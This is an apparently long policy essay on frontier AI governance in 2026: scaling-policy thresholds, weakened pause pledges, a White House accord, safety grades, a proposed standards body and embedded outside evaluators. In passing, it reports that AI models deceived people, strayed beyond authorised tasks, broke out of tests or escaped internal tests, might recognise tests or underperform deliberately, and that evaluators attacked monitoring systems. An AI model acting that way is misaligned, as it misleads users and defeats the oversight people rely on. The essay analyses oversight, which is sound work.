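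The lowest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers any model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For any such model, Anthropic promises to screen users' requests and the model's answers with programs called classifiers, to reward outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and to protect the model's weights from theft. This part of the policy is fairly easy to check, because a chemist can judge whether the model's instructions would work and a hacker can try to get round the classifiers.

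The threshold that matters most for pacing, automated research and development, is much harder to measure. Anthropic treats it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

"Dramatically" here means at least twice as fast as both the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best sustained progress it has seen without such help. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times. At double that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 81 times. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

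In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress and AI tools brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be crossed, even though the company's research would depend heavily on AI. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That is sensible, but the company still has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

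### From a threshold to a decision

The threshold had its first real test in autumn 2026. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a separate review that November, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

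Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the 2 November version of its filing, it warned investors that it might be approaching the threshold, and in the 10 November version it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The company said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. So the rule worked before the full acceleration had arrived.

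Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It obliges the company to do five things:

- pursue ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers in the world;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- build an internal team that finds more ways past its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do;
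- publish risk reports and have at least one independent outsider review them.

Next to this list, Anthropic sets out a far more demanding standard that it thinks the whole industry should meet at the same threshold. Under this standard, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a hostile state could not steal or misuse the model, that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it, and that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

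The decision to go ahead starts with a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway.

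Outside reviewers may receive the report as late as a week after the board does, and Anthropic gives them 30 days to comment publicly. The company can therefore decide weeks before any outside reviewer comments. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier but has not committed to it.

### Who decides, and who may change the rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google, internal councils approve the response when a model nears a threshold in the Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found it unclear which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies could halt a release independently of its executives. It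 also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to go ahead | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on staff advice | Internal councils |
| Who may change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the same two people | Chief executive, on staff advice, though the board can reverse it | Google itself |
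| What may happen if rivals are careless | The main promises to delay do not apply | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Google may not adopt some safeguards |

Each company can therefore rewrite a rule that is about to become inconvenient. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company applied that standard to a new model for the first time. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a standard that a company can loosen just before applying it.

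Some revisions have made the rules stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to demand an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was much tougher. It arranged capabilities in levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

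On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says the world might end up less safe as a result.

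The same reasoning makes joint action attractive, and it is hard to dismiss. However, Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on the old promise in making important decisions. Someone who turned down another job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop can't undo that decision. In a follow-up post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

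Anthropic put three narrower promises in its place, two of which could still require a delay:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, and delay until it can.
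- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose three companies are about to cross the threshold, and two are careful and one is reckless. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. Its promises would not apply in the kind of race that people worry about most. This may happen often, because Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice entirely to Anthropic.

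In the two-developer game, a company like this slows down if it knows that its rival is slowing down. That is far better than racing regardless. But the company needs good evidence about its rivals before it will slow down, and it has little now.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

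Each of these clauses looks reasonable alone, but together they are more worrying because a single careless release could allow several companies to relax their safety policies at once. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

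### Joint pledges in 2023 and 2024

Companies might be more likely to keep a pledge they make together, since none of them would be acting alone. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

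*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme for each commitment to grade all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

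A zero means that the company had shown the public no evidence of protecting its weights. The weights may still have been protected, since a security team may have good reasons to keep its measures secret. But rivals have no reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

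At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in early 2025. The policies would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In extreme cases, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included Mistral of France, Musk's xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai.

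Most of the largest developers published a policy, which is an achievement of the Seoul pledge, but others did not. In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to produce a full one.

Publishing a safety policy proves less than it seems to about whether a company is keeping its pledges, because each company sets its own thresholds. A company that finds a threshold too strict can raise it, or change what it must do once the threshold is crossed, and still claim to be keeping its word. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy is hard to reconcile with the intent of the Seoul pledge, though it may comply with the wording.

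### The White House accord of 2026

The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

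The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, is short and has four layers:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
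- **An internal checking team.** Separate staff make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and see that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that governments might one day turn the four layers into law.

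The mention of hacking shows how quickly the summer's incidents affected the companies' promises. The accord also applies during training, so a company could not excuse a breach like the one at Hugging Face by saying it had never released the model. If all four layers worked, an engineer who ignored a warning would have to get past a checking team, an auditor and a committee of directors.

The accord is much weaker on what happens when its safeguards don't work. It has no penalties and names no auditor. It also sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could hire six auditors who test for different things. It does not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reporting. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop, and none of its four layers limits the speed of development.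 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves.

Londono (2026) is more hopeful in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise, because American law already forbids businesses to deceive their customers. This could give the accord some force without a new law. But the commission would have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word with no agreed meaning here. It would also have to be willing to bring the case, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump told journalists that AI companies should police themselves.

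### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, publishes the broadest regular assessment of AI companies' safety practices. Its summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

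| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The experts called their efforts so far "entirely inadequate". Since the previous index, in the winter of 2025, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+.

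These grades deserve some caution. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence and whether it answered the survey. The experts could weight each indicator as they liked, so nobody can tell how much these two affected the results. The institute also admits that it had to take the companies' official reports as truthful and cannot always distinguish a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. This probably matters most for the companies with the lowest grades, several of which published very little and ignored the survey.

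The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for measuring danger. All the companies faced the same questions, and their grades vary widely. Grades for safety frameworks, for instance, range from B− to F, although Anthropic and Mistral had both signed the Seoul pledge. The pledge evidently did not bring its signatories close to a common standard.

### Restraint that cost something

The index closed before the July breach, so it missed the period when companies made their largest sacrifices. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

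In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must also make a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by employees and again before release.

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cited reports that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra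 on most alignment tests.

These were real sacrifices, since pausing training leaves a frontier company's extremely expensive computers underused. But each pause lasted two weeks or less, and the second directly followed an incident. Shelving the model was also an easier decision because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or abandons its task to do other things, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers love when only its safety team is afraid of it.

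Anthropic's main step comes closer to meeting that test. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment first, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

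Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the other measures. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. Staff may still use new frontier models for safety and security research during the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

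A six-week delay is large relative to Anthropic's lead over its rivals but small relative to its pace of progress. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, the delay uses up half the lead, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" for this reason. If Anthropic really develops AI twice as fast as it did a year ago, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the earlier pace. Smaller research projects have also continued throughout the delay, which makes up some of the lost time.

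The delay nevertheless went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the company's share filing to mean that it would host embedded evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did too. Anthropic could afford to wait, because it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors punish a company for a short delay.

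Rivals did not obviously slow down in response. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, but these would not by themselves slow progress toward that level. Anthropic had itself released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

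The argument over Anthropic's wider record involves the same distinction between what a company sells and how fast it builds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Amodei defended the company by listing choices that had cost it money. He said it had delayed the release of its Mythos model, filtered questions about biology very aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Pentagon. The list from his critic Nathan Calvin included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on faster AI research and the abandoned promise to pause.

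Both lists can be accurate. Most of Amodei's examples concern what Anthropic sells and to whom, while several of Calvin's concern how fast it develops AI. A company can turn away customers at considerable cost and still race to develop AI. Until the autumn of 2026, frontier companies had been much more willing to hold back products than research, and the training delay is one of the few clear exceptions.

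### Models that stay inside the company

A company that doesn't release a dangerous model may still run it internally. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and some were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

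Keeping a model private protects the public from some dangers, because terrorists can't ask it for help and criminals can't use it to break into a hospital's computers. But the company can still use thousands of copies to work on a successor, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

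Competition makes internal use of unreleased models especially tempting. A company that withholds a model loses sales but can still use it for research, so the company can look restrained to the public while speeding up its own work.

Safety policies have only partly caught up with the risks of internal use. In the summer the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to assess those risks before a model spread through the company rather than after. OpenAI's new reviews should now do this. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to internal use. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document for legal purposes, its "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on internal use. If he is right, the document California can enforce may not contain Anthropic's strongest promises.

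Under its main policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and the policy sets no deadline for it. The company's new waiting period lasts only 14 days from the end of training. Such a model could therefore be used for weeks to help build the next one before the public learned that it existed.

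## A joint standards body and outside evaluators

The heads of two frontier AI companies have proposed ways for outsiders to look more closely at their models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body to test every frontier model shortly before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants outside evaluators to work inside each company all year with much the same access as staff, so they could learn about an unreleased model on the day staff started using it.

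### Hassabis's testing body

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, quotes his view that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost any mental task, was "probably only a few short years away". He wanted the United States to create a body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' watchdog. It would work in four steps:

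1. The body chooses benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer hands the model over up to 30 days before it plans to release it.
3. Experts test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people.
4. Developers take part voluntarily at first. Later, a model has to pass before a company can sell it in the United States.

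Benchmarks avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a small model that became dangerous through better training methods would still have to go through the tests. But a developer could train a model to score just below the benchmark's threshold, and a model that had learned to deceive its testers might do badly on purpose.

The tests would also come too late to prevent a breach during internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face. A model that a company never meant to sell would not be checked.

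Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top engineers and a great deal of computing power. Funding "would need to be substantial", he wrote in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A levy on every member is safer than a fee from one client, since no single company can punish a bad result by taking its business elsewhere. That protection is weaker in a small voluntary body: if three companies each paid a third of the budget, one that failed a test could leave, and the body would lose a third of its funding.

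He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous. It would see every member's test results, so it could tell each developer whether the others had stopped. In the two-developer game, that information is enough when each side wants to match the other. But the body would see only models that were nearly ready for sale, so a developer could postpone its releases as agreed and continue its research at full speed.

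### From a federal body to a private one

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint body when Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had also told the three companies to find an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. By late September they had decided to go ahead alone. They tentatively called the body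 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Without federal oversight, the body would be considerably weaker, because FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law. In Van Koten and Ortmann's example, too, the industry's association investigated far less when it had no government backing. The Standards Authority would start without such backing, although some company representatives hope for a link with the government later.

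| | What the companies reportedly plan | What they have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the body | Who else may join, and on what terms |
| Leadership | A chief executive, a chair and scientific advisers | Who they will be, and how many seats the public gets |
| Testing | Support for outside organisations that test models before release | Whether the body also runs its own tests |
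| Auditors | Common qualifications | How strict the rules on conflicts of interest are |
| Incidents | Guidelines for reporting them | Whether the public sees the reports |
| Sanctions | None described | What happens to a member that ignores the standards |

The working group disagrees about testing because some members think the government's own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lack the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists agreements between CAISI and five developers, including all three founders of the Standards Authority, but CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model. A well-funded private laboratory could run more tests than CAISI does now, but it could also give the government an excuse never to hire enough testers of its own.

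Common qualifications for auditors would fix one fault of the White House accord, which lets each company pick an auditor with its own methods. But if the companies decide who counts as qualified, they can exclude an evaluator whose findings they dislike, so the make-up of the board matters a great deal. FINRA's rules give public members more seats on its board than industry members.

The working group has considered people from both American parties to lead the body, which might help it survive a change of government. Asianet Newsable names Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, as possible chief executives. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair.

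Few people have the right expertise to serve as scientific advisers. One possible adviser is Beth Barnes, who runs METR, the non-profit that evaluates Anthropic's models. She might help write the qualifications that METR itself would have to meet. Another is Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject extremely well but would need to recuse themselves from some decisions.

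Companies outside the founding group have reason to be suspicious. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wants to know who writes them and whose interests they protect. A test that costs $5 million is a trivial expense for Google but might stop a small company from releasing a model. Charging companies according to their size and letting small ones vote would address part of the complaint.

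Chinese developers are unlikely to join a body that their main American rivals founded, especially when one of those rivals wants tighter limits on selling chips to China. Hassabis's original plan addressed this by eventually requiring any company that wanted American customers to pass its tests, but a voluntary body cannot keep anyone out of the American market.

Testing before release is especially valuable for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The founders have not said publicly how the Standards Authority would treat these models.

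One news aggregator reported that the body formally launched in October. Neither the three companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so as of early December 2026 the Standards Authority is best regarded as a plan.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Embedded evaluators are meant to see how a company develops its models, which testing only the finished models would not show. Amodei wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that they can "watch models take shape in training". They can also follow release decisions and talk to the staff who made them.

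Access of this kind is useful partly because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An evaluator inside the company can compare a model's test results with its behaviour during ordinary work, when it had less reason to think anyone was grading it.

A company searching its own records can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in July staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month. They had overlooked another batch of tests that also had internet access, which they found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched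 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Testing the finished Claude could not have revealed the January break-in, because an early version had carried it out.

Evaluators with inside access can also test the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Customers never touch these systems, so only someone with such access can try to get past them. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. That autumn, another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier that year in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

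The amount of material is a serious obstacle. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell argues that big banks have larger teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. The number of transcripts supports his point. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million for closer review. Six people each reading one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 13 years to read them all.

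Anthropic had Claude read them instead. Outside evaluators will have to use AI in the same way, and if the only model good enough for the job is the one under suspicion, they cannot fully trust what it reports. They can reduce this problem by using a rival company's model and reading a random sample themselves.

Giving outsiders access also creates some risk. A single outside partner built all the misconfigured tests in which Claude broke out. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several frontier companies is an attractive target for spies.

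### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's promise

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

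These terms followed a dispute about publication. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits or redactions. Anthropic then gave up its veto over METR's findings. It can still remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction.

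Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Can they publish without Anthropic's approval? | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for one narrow investigation | No | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Yes, with redactions they can dispute publicly | No evaluator announced by mid-October |
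| Third | About as much as an employee | Yes, on similar terms to the second tier | METR |

The METR team reports to METR and publishes its assessments. Unlike a bank supervisor, it is not backed by a public agency that can give the company orders.

The announcements do not say who can dismiss the evaluators. Since no law requires the arrangement, Anthropic could presumably end it. Dismissing METR after a critical finding would embarrass the company, which gives METR some protection. Anthropic could more quietly let an agreement lapse or move a troublesome evaluator to a lower tier. A fixed term of several years, with a promise to publish the reason for any early dismissal, would make both harder.

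OpenAI has gone less far than Anthropic. Its monitoring exercise lasted three weeks, whereas an embedded evaluator stays on. Altman had offered matching access, but OpenAI had not yet provided it when METR moved into Anthropic's offices.

### Who pays, and who is independent

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from a common pool or governments. In October, Accenture's access and publication rights were still more limited than METR's.

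On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier company or be governed by one, should have no other significant business with such companies, and should accept no payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture clearly meets the first condition but has trouble meeting the second. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group that would bring Claude to large companies and include training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Accenture's evaluators called Claude dangerous, its consultants would find Claude harder to recommend. On the third condition, neither company has suggested that Accenture's fee depends on its verdict. But even with a fixed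 fee, Accenture would have a reason to be lenient if it hoped to renew the contract.

METR looks more independent on paper. It relies on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It does accept free access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains, and uses some of it for its own research and engineering. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one company's goodwill, but it still needs the companies' permission to do its present work.

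David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of these ties are real. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received more than $1 million in 2022 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic. The grant is weak evidence that anybody at Anthropic influences METR's conclusions, because it came before METR became a separate organisation and is small compared with what METR raises now.

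Current donors are a more likely source of conflicts of interest. A donor who owned a large stake in Anthropic could lose money from a harsh review, and a rule against taking money from AI companies and their executives doesn't exclude outside shareholders. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing its large donors' holdings in frontier companies. The social ties are harder to remove, because people who understand frontier models have mostly studied, worked or lived with one another.

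Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets its own standard, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. This is sensible, but Anthropic still chooses among the evaluators who qualify. A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid the strict ones without asking anyone for leniency. Pooled funding would help more if whoever ran the pool also assigned the evaluators, and the Standards Authority could do this if its founders were willing to give up that choice. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

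### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of how an outside evaluator behaves. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

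The August report had to show that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It argues that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model did turn out to be misaligned, the report argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

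METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, which Anthropic can improve most directly.

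If a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, its developer still has to make it safe before it becomes more capable. METR itself estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have had no way to know that it was too reassuring.

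The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the new terms applied, and did not check the systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says that the company removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer who knows about a veto may soften criticism without noticing, but the published criticism is blunt.

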